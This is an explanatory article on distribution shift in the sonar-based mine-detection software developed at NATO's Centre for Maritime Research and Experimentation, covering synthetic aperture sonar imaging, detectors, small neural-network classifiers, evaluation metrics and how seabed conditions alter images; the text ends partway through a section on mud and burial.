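# Distribution shift in machine learning for mine hunting at NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation

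## What does the centre do, and why can a new seabed mislead a classifier?

NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) is a military research laboratory in La Spezia, Italy. Among other things, its scientists train neural networks to find naval mines in sonar images, and they run those networks on uncrewed underwater vehicles that survey the seabed. They train each network on many small sonar images labelled "mine" or "not a mine", which come from places where the centre has already sailed. But a navy may need the network over a different seabed, in different water, or against a type of mine that no earlier trial recorded. Distribution shift is this difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

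### The centre and its mine warfare programme

NATO opened the laboratory on 2 May 1959 as the SACLANT ASW Research Centre, with initial funding from the United States. It worked on anti-submarine warfare (ASW) under the Supreme Allied Commander Atlantic (SACLANT). According to CMRE's *History*, it became the SACLANT Undersea Research Centre in 1987 and the NATO Undersea Research Centre in 2003. Its work on mines grew in the 1990s, with research on high-frequency acoustics, and after 2003 it took up synthetic aperture sonar and underwater autonomy. According to SeaDataNet, a European marine data network, the centre took its present form on 1 July 2012, when the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, established it within the alliance's new Science and Technology Organization.

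The centre is an executive body of that organization, which answers to the Council through NATO's Military Committee and its Conference of National Armaments Directors. CMRE's *Annual report 2025* describes the mission as research and technology development for the maritime domain, with "field-tested" results. *Robotics at CMRE* (Faggiani and Ferri, 2024) describes a small staff of about 143 people, 50 of them scientists. The centre has its own research ships and regularly takes its equipment to sea alongside national navies. *NATO maritime exercise tests 300 drones in push for uncrewed supremacy* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists it among the Portuguese Navy's partners in running REPMUS 2026, an exercise that brought 300 uncrewed systems to Portugal between 31 August and 25 September.

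Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares the alliance's future forces, pays for the mine warfare programme. The case for the programme starts with how little mines cost compared with the ships they can disable. CMRE's *Autonomous Naval Mine Warfare*, the programme's entry in the 2025 annual report, reports that in 1991 a Manta mine worth a few tens of thousands of dollars put USS Princeton, a two-year-old ship worth $2 billion, out of the Gulf War. Since then, Ukraine and Russia have both laid mines in the Black Sea.

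The programme's research in 2025 included a framework for identifying mines that does not depend on one type of sensor, a standard NATO format for exchanging sonar data, a physics-based simulator of how well acoustic systems sense mines, and search strategies for use after a first pass over an area. It also covered drifting mines and command-and-control standards, and the team ran a sea trial to collect data for automatic recognition with new sonars. Some of this work is relevant to distribution shift, although the list does not name it. A common data format, for instance, would make it easier for navies to pool images from different seabeds.

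### From survey to disposal

Mine hunting has four steps. Detection marks every place on the seabed where something might be lying. Classification sorts those marks into harmless ones and mine-like contacts. Identification examines each mine-like contact more closely, with a camera, a short-range sonar or a diver, to establish whether it is a mine. Neutralisation destroys the mine or makes it safe.

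If the first step misses a mine, the later steps never examine it, and it stays live in a channel that a commander may believe is clear. A false alarm does less harm, though it still requires a trip to the spot to inspect the object.

People still do much of this work. In May 2026, ships from eight nations, nine diving teams and five teams with autonomous underwater vehicles searched for old ordnance off Latvia, according to Trident Newspaper's *Open Spirit 2026 delivers real world impact in the Baltic Sea* (2026). CMRE calls such operations difficult, slow and very dangerous. Samantha Dugelay, who led three of the centre's mine projects, says in *NATO's Autonomous UUVs are Working Together to Find Mines* (Lundquist, 2021) that vehicles can speed up the operation and that "we want to take the human completely out of the minefield". Removing people makes the software more important, because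 a vehicle with no operator nearby has to decide on board which contacts to inspect again.

The centre divides the steps among several vehicles. MUSCLE, a torpedo-shaped vehicle 21 inches in diameter, surveys wide areas with a synthetic aperture sonar. It processes the images on board and, during the survey, runs automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds and classifies possible targets. BIONDo, which is small enough for two people to carry, inspects the contacts that MUSCLE reports. *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22* (Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues, 2023) describes BIONDo's acoustic camera, which forms images from sound at up to 15 metres in one mode and up to 5 metres in a finer one.

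Black CAT, short for Collaborative Autonomy Testbed, is nearly identical to MUSCLE, with a forward-looking sonar and an optical camera. Hydro International's *‘Double-muscled’ Start for CMRE 2017 Scientific Campaigns* (2017) covered its debut in a Greek exercise, where the centre used it to practise finding a known target again. This is difficult because satellite positioning does not work under water.

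Faggiani and Ferri write that the programme is limited to water between 10 and 100 metres deep and to "proud" targets, which lie on the seabed. Detecting buried mines requires lower frequencies, which penetrate sediment, and the centre has been developing a separate sonar for this.

### How synthetic aperture sonar forms an image

A sonar sends out a pulse of sound, called a ping, and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Direction is harder to measure, because a row of receivers of length L can separate two objects only if the angle between them is at least about λ/L radians, where λ is the wavelength of the sound. The smallest patch that an ordinary sonar can resolve along its track is therefore about Rλ/L long, which grows with the range R.

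Hansen's *Introduction to Synthetic Aperture Sonar* gives figures for HISAS 1030, a Norwegian system with a wavelength of 1.5 centimetres and a receiver array 1.2 metres long. Used as an ordinary sonar, that array would resolve about 1.25 metres at a range of 100 metres and 2.5 metres at 200, which is too coarse to show the shape of an oil drum 0.9 metres long.

Synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) overcomes the limit by combining echoes from repeated pings along the vehicle's track. For each spot on the seabed, the software calculates how long sound takes to travel there and back from each position, shifts the recorded echoes by those delays and adds them up. Echoes from that spot reinforce one another, and the rest largely cancel. The sum behaves like the output of a single array equal in length to the stretch of track that contributed to it.

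A distant spot stays inside the sonar's beam for longer than a near one, so more pings contribute to its image. At range R and wavelength λ, the synthetic array is about Rλ/d long, where d is the size of one receiver element. The resolution is Rλ divided by twice that length, because the transmitter moves as well as the receiver. This simplifies to d/2, which doesn't depend on range or wavelength. The specified resolution of HISAS 1030 is 3 centimetres at both 50 and 200 metres. In one of Hansen's examples, the synthetic array is about 90 metres long at the maximum range of 325 metres.

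The software needs the speed of sound, which can vary by up to 2% along the path, and the sonar's position to within a fraction of a wavelength. Errors in either blur the image, which is one of several physical reasons images differ from place to place.

In such an image, the side of an object that faces the sonar appears bright because it returns a strong echo. The object also blocks sound from reaching a strip of seabed behind it, so that strip returns no echo and appears as a dark shadow. On a flat bottom, by similar triangles, an object of height h at horizontal distance r from a sonar at altitude H casts a shadow of length rh/(H − h). With the sonar 10 metres above the seabed, an object half a metre high casts a shadow 2.6 metres long at a distance of 50 metres and 5.3 metres long at 100 metres. The shadow often shows the object's outline better than the echo does.

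A shadow can also mislead. Hansen shows two drums of the same size on the same seabed, one 73 metres from the sonar and the other 112. The shadow of the nearer drum contains stray echoes, and the back of the drum is visible through its front. The farther drum has a darker, cleaner shadow. Photographs show that the nearer drum is full of holes, which let sound through and explain the difference. Two objects that a person would call by the same name gave noticeably different images, even though the seabed, water and sonar were the same.

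### What distribution shift means

ATR usually works in two stages. A detector marks suspicious places in the full sonar image, and a classifier, here a neural network, scores each one as mine or not mine. The classifier receives an image chip, a small picture cut out around one detection.

Each example pairs an image chip x with its true label y. The training data follow a joint probability distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each combination of chip and label occurs in the surveys that supplied the examples. The data the classifier receives in use follow a distribution q(x, y). Distribution shift means that p and q differ.

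Dugelay, Williams and colleagues (2019) explain in *Enabling Autonomous Mine Countermeasures for the NATO Alliance* that the centre trains its networks from scratch on images that MUSCLE gathered over about a decade of sea experiments at various locations. Angeliki Xenaki, a physicist at the centre, told Lundquist that the team uses purpose-built targets so it knows what it is looking at. The training distribution p therefore reflects where the trials took place and which dummy mines the centre put on the seabed.

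Training adjusts a network f until its average error on examples from p is low. The long-run value of this average is R_p(f), and the corresponding average in use is R_q(f). A low R_p(f) does not guarantee a low R_q(f), because images that are rare under p have little influence on training and may be common under q. If every training image came from smooth sand, where hardly anything except a target casts a crisp shadow, a network could do very well by treating crisp shadows as the sign of a mine, and nothing in its training would penalise that rule. Over sand ripples, which are regular ridges that each cast a shadow, the same rule would produce false alarms all over the image.

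The joint distribution can change in different ways, and the remedies differ too.

The mix of images, p(x), changes, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In mine hunting, the obvious example is moving from smooth sand to rippled sand.

**Targets become more or less common.** In label shift, the proportions of mines and rocks, p(y), change, but the appearance of each class does not. Trial organisers deliberately place a number of targets, whereas a shipping lane in a crisis may hold two mines or none among thousands of rocks. A classifier whose scores reflect the trial's proportions will report mines in the lane far too often.

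**The meaning of "target" changes.** The same image now needs a different label, so p(y | x) shifts (concept shift). In *Deep learning-based SAS image classification with supplementary information of imaging geometry*, Warakagoda and Midtgaard trained a Norwegian classifier to sort image chips into cylinders, truncated cones, wedges and clutter, which covered everything else, including irregular objects. If a navy starts to worry about improvised explosive devices, the same image of an irregular object may have to be labelled as a target.

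In practice, moving to a new place tends to mix these shifts. A mine of an unfamiliar shape, for example, changes how targets look in images even if the seabed and the number of mines stay the same.

Some seabeds are harder to search than others, so a poor result in a new place isn't always due to distribution shift. During the exercise ESPMINEX18, Dugelay and colleagues used MUSCLE's data to draw a residual risk map, which gives the probability that a mine in each cell of the seabed would have gone undetected. The map showed bands of higher risk where there were sand ripples. Ripple shadows can cover an object, and training on more rippled seabeds can't recover an echo that never came back. Dugelay and colleagues recommended surveying those areas again from another angle, which addresses the shadows without changing the network.

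The two explanations can be separated in principle. Let f_p be a network trained on the old data and f_q one trained on plenty of data from the new place. The extra error that the old network makes there splits into two parts:

R_q(f_p) − R_p(f_p) = [R_q(f_p) − R_q(f_q)] + [R_q(f_q) − R_p(f_p)]

The first bracket is how much worse the classifier does because it was trained on the wrong data. The second is the difference in difficulty between the sites, which would remain even after perfect retraining. Measuring the first bracket takes a large labelled data set from the new site, which is usually unavailable. Blanford and Williams, in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, note that gathering more training data by experiment can be prohibitively expensive. Many reports of weak performance at sea therefore don't establish how much of it comes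 from the training data and how much from the site.

### Measuring a classifier

The probability of detection is the share of real targets that the system reports. A test of the classifier alone includes only targets that the detector has already marked. If the detector finds 80% of the mines and the classifier accepts 90% of those, the whole system finds 72%. The probability of detection also depends on where the target lies relative to the vehicle. When Pailhas and colleagues plan a survey, they use a curve of the probability of detection and classification against range, and they allow for a blind strip directly beneath the vehicle.

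A false alarm is a harmless object or patch of seabed that the system reports as a target. Mine hunters usually count false alarms per square kilometre, because the commander needs an area cleared and each false alarm in it requires a visit.

The third measure is AUC, the area under a curve. A classifier scores each image chip, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a chip counts as a mine. Lowering the threshold accepts more targets but also more clutter. The curve plots the share of targets accepted against the share of clutter accepted at every possible threshold. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. Equivalently, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of clutter.

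Plain accuracy, the share of all chips labelled correctly, is a poor guide in this field. About 68,000 of the roughly 72,000 chips that Warakagoda and Midtgaard collected were clutter, so a program that called every chip clutter would be right around 95% of the time and would never find a mine. The two researchers make the same point about their data and prefer AUC.

This invented example shows that accuracy reveals little about a change of site. Each row describes one square kilometre, and the numbers refer to chips the detector has passed on.

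| Site | Targets | Clutter chips | Targets reported | False alarms per km² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth sand, many dummy targets | 50 | 500 | 45 (90%) | 25 | 94.5% |
| Rocky seabed, few targets | 10 | 5,000 | 9 (90%) | 250 | 95.0% |
| Unfamiliar seabed, few targets | 10 | 500 | 4 (40%) | 25 | 93.9% |

Accuracy barely changes on either seabed. On the rocky seabed, the classifier has the same error rates as on smooth sand, but the follow-up vehicle has ten times as many false alarms to inspect, and fewer than one alarm in 25 is a target. On the unfamiliar seabed, the classifier misses six out of ten targets, but its accuracy drops by less than one percentage point.

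AUC is less affected when only the proportion of targets changes, because it measures how well the scores rank targets above clutter, however many there are of each. But it doesn't measure whether a particular threshold still works. Suppose hazier images at a new site halve every score. The chips keep the same ranking, so the AUC stays the same, but a threshold of 0.5 carried over from the old site now rejects every target that would previously have scored below 1. A vehicle working alone has to apply some threshold, and it has no labelled data from the new site to help choose a better one.

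Trials with few targets also give imprecise results, for reasons unrelated to machine learning. A system that reports nine of ten targets has a measured probability of detection of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%. In trials this small, the measured probability at two sites could differ by 20 percentage points by chance alone.

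## How does the software decide that a sonar contact is a mine?

MUSCLE's software forms a sonar image, runs the detector and the classifier, and then merges detections that probably come from the same object. The detector follows rules that people wrote, while the classifier consists of several neural networks trained on labelled examples, so a new seabed can cause errors in each for different reasons.

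### From echoes to pixels

Beamforming, the step that delays the echoes and adds them up, produces an image in which every pixel is a complex number. The number's magnitude is the strength of the echo, and its phase is the point the returning wave had reached in its cycle. Isaac Gerg of Penn State and David Williams, then at the centre, worked with these raw images and reported in *Additional Representations for Improving Synthetic Aperture Sonar Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) that echo strengths in a single image can span more than 80 decibels, or a factor of 10,000 in amplitude. The software compresses that range so that a person can read the image, and it usually discards the phase. Classifiers tend to receive the same image, although it wasn't designed for them.

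MUSCLE's sonar operates at around 300 kilohertz. *Through-the-Sonar Seafloor Characterization Using Lacunarity* (Williams, 2015) gives its theoretical resolution as 2.5 centimetres along the vehicle's track and 1.5 centimetres across it, with more than 14 million pixels in a standard image. At that resolution, one image covers about 5,000 square metres of seabed, and an object half a metre across fills about 20 by 33 pixels.

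### The Mondrian detector

Almost all of those pixels show bare seabed. Gerg and Williams put the usual ratio of background to targets at around 1,000 to 1. They ran the Mondrian detector, which the centre's vehicles have also used, over the images. Keeping only the places it marked reduced the ratio to about 10 to 1.

Mondrian searches for a bright echo, called the highlight, with a shadow behind it. *Through-the-sensor performance estimation of the Mondrian detection algorithm in sonar imagery* (Gips and Williams, 2019) describes the core stage, which divides a small area of the image into rectangular patches of different sizes, since the shadow is generally larger than the highlight. This stage computes the mean intensity of each patch and compares the means with thresholds. If the highlight patch is bright enough and the shadow patch is dark enough, it marks the area as a detection.

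Averaging over rectangles all across a 14-million-pixel image sounds slow, but there is a shortcut. The software first builds an integral image I, in which the entry I(r, c) is the sum of every original pixel above and to the left of row r and column c. The sum over any rectangle then takes four look-ups:

sum = I(bottom right) − I(top right) − I(bottom left) + I(top left)

A square of seabed two metres on a side contains 10,560 MUSCLE pixels, and this formula replaces 10,560 additions with three. *Fast target detection in synthetic aperture sonar imagery* (Williams, 2015) describes an earlier MUSCLE detector that used the same formula. That detector also used a cascade, a series of tests each applied only to the places that passed the previous one, and it estimated the direction of any sand ripples. It adapted to each image, so it needed no training data. *On the Utility of Multiple Sonar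 Imaging Bands for Underwater Object Recognition* (Williams, 2022) describes a later detector, MondrianB, which also needs no labelled examples and accepts images from several frequency bands at once.

Gips and Williams model the intensities of highlight, shadow and background with gamma distributions, a family of probability curves for positive quantities. This lets them calculate how often a real target will fail a test. As an invented example, suppose shadow pixels follow the simplest gamma distribution, the exponential, and fail the test if they exceed twice their average intensity. A single pixel then fails 13.5% of the time, but the mean of ten independent pixels fails only 0.5% of the time, so averaging makes the test more reliable. Now suppose the mine and the detector stay the same, but noise fills in the shadow until its average reaches 90% of the threshold. The ten-pixel mean then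 fails about a third of the time.

A detector that uses no training data can still perform worse in a new place. Its thresholds and patch sizes are set for an object that lies on the seabed, reflects sound back to the sonar and leaves a clear shadow behind it. According to a patent specification from the European Patent Office, a partly buried mine may reflect the sound away and leave a shadow with no highlight. Things other than mines can also fit these settings. Hydro International's *Automated Side-scan Data Analysis* describes another detector that looks for a peak followed by a shadow, and reports that sand waves often had a signature similar to a target's.

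The Canadian laboratory DRDC Atlantic (2013) tested its own detector, which found only 39% of the mine-like objects in the test set. Australian defence researchers then gave the team the correct answers, and the team traced much of the poor performance to a fixed rule constraining the output of a filter. Removing the rule improved the result very significantly. Because the team had already seen the answers, the improved result isn't an independent test, but it does show how much one hand-written rule can reduce detection on unfamiliar data.

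### From chip to score

Gerg and Williams cut chips five metres square around Mondrian's detections. The half-metre object in the earlier example casts a 5.3-metre shadow at a distance of 100 metres, so a chip this size can cut off the end of a shadow.

The centre's work on neural networks for these chips began with Williams's *Underwater target classification in synthetic aperture sonar imagery* (2016). Dugelay and colleagues say this made the centre the first in underwater mine countermeasures to adopt convolutional neural networks (CNNs). They say the centre has avoided networks trained on photographs and has designed much smaller ones for sonar.

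*Deep Transfer Learning Across Targets and Sensors with Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data* (Williams, 2023) fully describes a later network of the same family. Williams published it from Penn State after leaving the centre, so it illustrates the design but isn't necessarily the network MUSCLE carries. It takes a chip of 300 by 300 pixels as input and has eight convolutional layers with four filters each, for a total of 2,169 parameters.

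A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights, sums the products, adds a constant, and writes the result into a new image called a channel. Four filters produce four channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all four as input. The network sets negative results to zero after every convolutional layer. Between groups of layers, it shrinks the channels by averaging neighbouring values, so later filters cover a wider stretch of seabed.

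In a layer of four 5 by 5 filters that read four channels, each filter has 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 weights and one constant, so the layer has 404 parameters. A first layer with filters of the same size has 104, because it reads only one channel. Five layers of 5 by 5 filters, three of 3 by 3 and five parameters at the output would give exactly the published total. Connecting every pixel of the chip directly to four nodes would take 360,004 parameters. Convolution needs far fewer because it applies the same weights across the whole image, which suits this task because a mine looks much the same wherever it lies within the chip.

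After the last averaging step, the network has reduced the chip's 90,000 pixels to four numbers, one per channel. The final layer uses only these numbers to calculate a probability that the chip shows a target.

Before any of this, the software has to put the pixel values on a common scale. Blanford and Williams, who used networks of this kind to compare real and simulated images, measured every pixel relative to the brightest one in its chip and cut off everything more than 40 decibels below it. Turning up the sonar's overall gain then doesn't change the input. The scaling can't correct a difference that affects only part of the image, such as a shadow that noise has filled in.

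### Balanced batches and several networks

Training adjusts the network's parameters one batch of chips at a time. Williams used batches of 64, with equal numbers of targets and clutter. Gerg and Williams's training data contained 2,912 target chips and 29,280 clutter chips, so a random batch of 64 would have contained about six targets. A network can do fairly well on such batches by giving nearly every chip a low score, but not on batches with 32 targets.

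Balancing introduces a label shift, because the network's scores correspond to data in which half of all chips show targets. Suppose it gives a chip a well-calibrated score of 0.9, or odds of nine to one. In a shipping lane with one target chip for every 500 clutter chips, the odds become 9 to 500, so the probability that this chip shows a target is under 2%, not the 90% a commander might infer from the score.

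Gerg and Williams also made extra target chips from the ones they had by cropping random four-metre squares out of the five-metre chips and by flipping chips in the along-track direction, which imitates the sonar passing the other way. Flipping a chip in the range direction would put the shadow between the sonar and the object, which can't happen.

Another difficulty is that balanced sampling uses only part of the clutter at a time, so the result depends on which chips were drawn. Averaging several networks reduces this variation. If M networks have errors of equal variance σ² and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average error is

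σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

Pailhas and colleagues describe the centre's classifier for MUSCLE as having eight networks. Averaging the outputs of eight networks reduces the variance to an eighth if the outputs are uncorrelated, but at a correlation of 0.9 the variance falls by less than a tenth. Gerg and Williams did not want to train several dozen networks, so they approximated the effect with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step.

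The formula also shows why an ensemble offers limited protection on a new seabed. Networks trained on the same surveys are likely to make the same mistakes. If none of the training images contained a certain kind of rock, all eight networks may give it a high score, and averaging the scores will not correct the error. Networks that receive different kinds of input are more likely to make different mistakes.

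### Phase and other inputs

The phase that ordinary processing discards may contain useful information. So may the power spectrum, which shows how much of the image's energy lies in fine or coarse patterns and in which directions they run. Gerg and Williams tried both on MUSCLE data, training on chips from eight trials between 2008 and 2013 and testing on five trials between 2014 and 2017. Their network had a separate path of convolutional layers for each type of input, and the paths joined just before the output. They also took VGG, a network already trained to sort 1.1 million photographs into 1,000 categories, and trained it further on the sonar chips.

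| Input | AUC on the later trials |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.984 |
| Phase | 0.814 |
| Power spectrum | 0.885 |
| Magnitude and phase | 0.984 |
| Magnitude and power spectrum | 0.988 |
| Magnitude, phase and power spectrum | 0.983 |
| Magnitude, with the network pretrained on photographs | 0.989 |

Phase alone separated targets from clutter much better than chance, but adding it to magnitude did not improve the results. Adding the power spectrum to magnitude reduced the share of target and clutter pairs that the network ranked in the wrong order from 1.6% to 1.2%.

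All of these AUCs are probably a little too high. Gerg and Williams decided when to stop training by watching the AUC on the test chips, so the test data influenced the networks they were testing. They found the improvements statistically significant, but their test compared 100 resampled AUCs per network, and with enough resampling even a trivial difference will appear significant.

In the final layer of the network's magnitude path, the weights formed a pattern like a highlight next to a shadow. The network had learned from examples much the same cue that Mondrian's rules specify, so at a new site, a seabed that hides shadows could make the detector and the classifier fail together.

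Gerg and Williams also plotted the internal features of the network that received both magnitude and power spectrum. The chips fell into clusters that matched the trial they came from, although no one had given the network the names of the trials. Magnitude alone produced no such clusters. They suggested that differences between trials in sediment, bottom texture or signal processing might explain the clusters, but left the question open. If signal processing is the cause, the power spectrum carries traces of how the centre processed each trial's data, and a network could come to depend on them. On these five trials, the combined input still gave a higher AUC overall than magnitude alone.

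SERDP-ESTCP, the environmental research programmes of the US Department of Defense, funded a framework for finding unexploded ordnance that extends the idea by joining any number of sonar representations just before the output. According to the project summary, ensembles built from different representations, views and network designs greatly reduced false alarms at the required detection rate. A follow-on SERDP-ESTCP project adapted the networks to three-dimensional sonar data. Dugelay and colleagues report that the centre has also used low-frequency "acoustic colour", which records how an object's echo varies with frequency and angle. They argue that networks built for photographs would have prevented this research, because such networks require an ordinary picture as input.

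### Do fewer parameters help?

The centre favours small networks partly because training data is scarce. Training has to determine every parameter, and a network with too many can memorise its examples, including accidental details such as the speckle around one dummy mine. Williams writes that the amount of data a CNN needs is directly proportional to its number of parameters. Small networks also suit a vehicle with limited computing power.

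The proportional rule does not always hold. In Gerg and Williams's comparison, VGG did slightly better on the same chips than the far smaller magnitude-only network, which had about 11,000 parameters. On one of the later trials, VGG reached an AUC of 0.981 against 0.946. A large network can evidently do well with about 32,000 sonar chips if it starts with filters that already respond to edges and textures. The small network almost matched VGG once it also had the power spectrum, so the result doesn't show that size itself is an advantage, but it does suggest that training on photographs can help a sonar classifier.

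Even a tiny network needs training examples. When Williams had only 50 examples of a new target, his 2,169-parameter network did worse if he trained it from scratch than if he first trained it to recognise other targets.

The evidence that small networks can work well is stronger. *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* (2021) reports that networks with three to six orders of magnitude fewer parameters than usual generalised strongly across data from diverse environments and matched or surpassed a human expert's results. According to SERDP-ESTCP's summary, small networks generalised well even to objects absent from their training. But both claims come from the people who developed the networks, and a small network's good results don't show how a large one would have done on the same task.

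The argument about parameters also doesn't cover distribution shift. A network with fewer parameters is less likely to fit accidents of the sample, so its error on training chips should be closer to its error on new chips from the same distribution. Under distribution shift, the new chips come from a different distribution. The rule "a crisp shadow means a mine" needs very few parameters, and a tiny network could learn it from smooth-sand data as readily as a large one. Limiting a network's size can stop it memorising individual rocks, but the patterns it learns may still not hold in the next bay.

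A fair test would train networks of many sizes from scratch on the same trials, choose their settings using other trials, and compare them on sites used in neither step. If the larger networks matched or beat the small ones there, the claim that smaller networks generalise better would fail, though small networks would still need less computation to run. If small networks made many errors on their own training chips, that would also count against the centre's design, since they would be too simple for the task. Pretraining needs a separate comparison, because VGG differed from the small network in both size and initial weights.

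### Scoring the whole image at once

A mine that fails Mondrian's tests never reaches the networks. Pailhas and colleagues describe a single-stage version that the centre developed with France's defence procurement agency. It has no separate detector and uses the eight networks the centre had already trained on chips.

A convolutional filter isn't tied to one image size, so the same weights can slide across a chip or the full sonar image. On the full image, each network produces a prediction map, a grid with one score for each neighbourhood. A simple iterative search turns the maps into a list of positions.

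The single-stage version takes more computing time because all eight networks must process every pixel of a MUSCLE image, even where the seabed is empty. Each image has about 210 times as many pixels as one five-metre chip. The vehicle's graphics processor could not run the networks in real time while also forming the images, so the single-stage version ran offline during the 2022 trials off Portugal. It found more of the targets than the older detector.

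Removing Mondrian also removes its fixed assumptions about highlights and shadows, but it makes the training data more important. If the networks learned only from chips that a detector had selected, their training included few examples of the plain seabed, image edges and faint textures that the detector discarded. Applying the networks to the whole image is then a distribution shift, even on a seabed the centre knows well. Adding ordinary patches of seabed to the training set would be an obvious remedy.

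### Merging repeated detections

Each version of the software outputs a list of positions with scores, and several of these may belong to one object. MUSCLE often passes the same spot more than once, and its position estimate drifts between passes, so a single mine can appear in the list as three contacts a few metres apart. Sending BIONDo to all three would waste time, but merging contacts wrongly could hide a second mine.

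Dugelay and colleagues proposed a method that uses a probability hypothesis density (PHD) filter. Instead of first deciding which detection belongs to which target, the filter keeps a map v(x) of the expected number of targets per unit of area. Adding up v over any region gives the expected number of targets there. For targets that don't move, the standard update after a pass that produced detections z is

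v′(x) = (1 − p) v(x) + Σ over z of p g(z|x) v(x) / [κ(z) + ∫ p g(z|u) v(u) du]

Here p is the probability of detecting a target, g(z|x) is the probability density of a detection at z from a target at x, and κ(z) is the density of false alarms. The first term lowers the expected count everywhere, to allow for targets that the pass missed. The sum then raises it around each detection by an amount that depends on how common false alarms are.

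Suppose the expected count around one spot is 0.5 and p is 0.8. If the vehicle passes and detects nothing, the count falls to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If it reports a detection there, and the detection is four times as likely to come from a real target as from a false alarm, the count becomes 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. Repeated detections build up a narrow peak, whose width indicates how uncertain the position is. A vehicle returning to inspect the contact can use that width to decide how large an area to search. In an illustration by Dugelay and colleagues, the algorithm merges 13 detections into six clusters, which correspond to four real targets and two false alarms.

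The filter still depends on values for p and κ that suit the place. If p comes from smooth sand but the vehicle is over ripples, where the true probability of detection might be 0.3, a pass without a detection should lower the count in the example only from 0.5 to 0.35. The filter would instead lower it to 0.1, so a mine that the vehicle was likely to miss would drop far down the list of places to revisit.

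## What changes in a sonar image when the seabed, the water or the target changes?

The bands of higher risk on the centre's ESPMINEX18 map followed the sand ripples. Rocks, plants, mud, the water, the vehicle's motion and the shape of the mine also alter a sonar image from one survey to the next. A network could learn to interpret some of these changes with enough examples, but others remove the evidence of the mine from the image.

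### Sand ripples

An object of height h at a distance r from a sonar at altitude H casts a shadow of length rh/(H − h). If the sonar is at an altitude of 12 metres, an object half a metre high and 60 metres away casts a shadow of about 2.6 metres. A ripple 0.1 metres high at the same distance casts one of about 0.5 metres.

If the ripples are one metre apart, their shadows cover half the seabed, and the image shows bright and dark stripes, each about half a metre wide. A mine's shadow darkens the two or three bright stripes it crosses but doesn't change the dark ones, so it appears as a few separate patches instead of one clean shape.

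The ripple shadows lengthen with range. At about 119 metres, each shadow reaches the next crest, and beyond that only the crests return an echo. A half-metre mine would still rise above the shadow, but a flat mine, or one mostly buried in the sand, could lie entirely within it.

The formula treats each crest as a thin wall on flat ground. A rounded ripple casts a shadow only where its far side slopes down more steeply than the incoming sound. At 60 metres, the sound arrives about 11 degrees below the horizontal. A sine-shaped ripple of this height and spacing has a steepest slope of about 17 degrees, so it still casts a shadow. The shadow is slightly shorter, at 0.43 metres.

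That slope applies to sound travelling straight across the ridges. At an angle, the sound covers the same rise and fall over a longer distance, so the slope along its path is gentler. Once the beam has turned by about 50 degrees, the slope drops below 11 degrees and the ripple shadows disappear. Sound travelling along the ridges meets no crests, but the mine still blocks it and casts a shadow.

MUSCLE's sonar points sideways, so the vehicle must cross the ridges at right angles for the beam to run along them. Hansen, Green and Callow, in *Image Enhancement in Synthetic Aperture Sonar*, likewise expect no ripple shadows on such a course. Dugelay and colleagues describe a simulated vehicle that turns to follow the ridges. On that course the beam would point straight across them, so they probably mean that the beam, rather than the vehicle, follows the ridges.

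Ripples can also look like targets. The method in *On sand ripple detection in synthetic aperture sonar imagery* finds ripples by searching for three highlight-shadow pairs, and the Mondrian detector searches for something close to a single pair. *BenthicDINO* (2026) notes that rocks and sand ripples both produce bright echoes followed by hard shadows in side-scan sonar, an older type of sideways-looking sonar.

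Training on one ripple field doesn't cover all of them, because a new bay can differ in any of the factors that affect how ripples appear in a sonar image. To simulate rippled sand realistically in *Simulation of rippled sand synthetic aperture sonar imagery*, Johnson and Lyons had to include the ripples' asymmetric shape, the acoustic properties of the sediment, the angle between sonar and ripples, the sonar's resolution and the noise.

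### Rocks, debris and rough ground

*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the term "acoustic mimics" for rock outcrops, boulders and sediment formations whose highlights and shadows resemble those of man-made targets. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), an operator looking at a top-down image may be unable to tell a mine from debris, such as a discarded tyre, and uses the shadow to decide. Anything that weakens shadows therefore also makes debris harder to reject.

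More clutter causes more false alarms, even when the clutter resembles the training data. In an invented example, a classifier wrongly accepts 5% of clutter chips on both smooth and rocky seabeds. On the smooth seabed, the detector passes on 20 clutter chips per square kilometre, which gives one false alarm. On the rocky seabed, it passes on 400, which gives 20.

To get back to one false alarm per square kilometre, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the classifier accepted only 0.25% of the clutter. If the classifier found 90% of targets at the old threshold, and the scores of targets and clutter follow bell curves of equal width, it would find about 55% at the new one. This is label shift, but if the rocks are of an unfamiliar kind, the images change too, and examples from that seabed could help.

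Rough ground also changes the statistics of the pixels. Sonar images have a grainy pattern called speckle, caused by interference between echoes from many small scatterers. Lyons, Olson and Hansen, in *Modeling the effect of random roughness on synthetic aperture sonar image statistics*, model random seabed slopes as brightening the speckle in some places and darkening it in others.

Suppose half the pixels in an image of a rough seabed have an average intensity of 1 and the other half 3, with exponential speckle in each half. About 1.8% of pixels then exceed five times the overall mean, compared with 0.7% on a uniform seabed. A threshold set at that level for the uniform seabed would let through nearly three times as many bright pixels on the rough one.

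### Seagrass, mud and burial

Seagrass leaves contain gas, which scatters sound strongly. Their echoes clutter the image in front of a mine, and the mine's shadow falls on the leaves instead of the sand. If the leaves reach height c, the shadow shortens to r(h − c)/(H − h). In the earlier geometry, a canopy 0.3 metres high would shorten the half-metre object's shadow from 2.6 metres to about 1 metre. A canopy taller than the mine could hide both its echo and its shadow.

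Sinking into mud has almost the same effect. If the half-metre object sinks 0.3 metres, the part above the mud again casts a shadow of about 1 metre. If a network was trained on dummy mines that sat on firm sand, its training images may not include any target with such a short shadow at that range.

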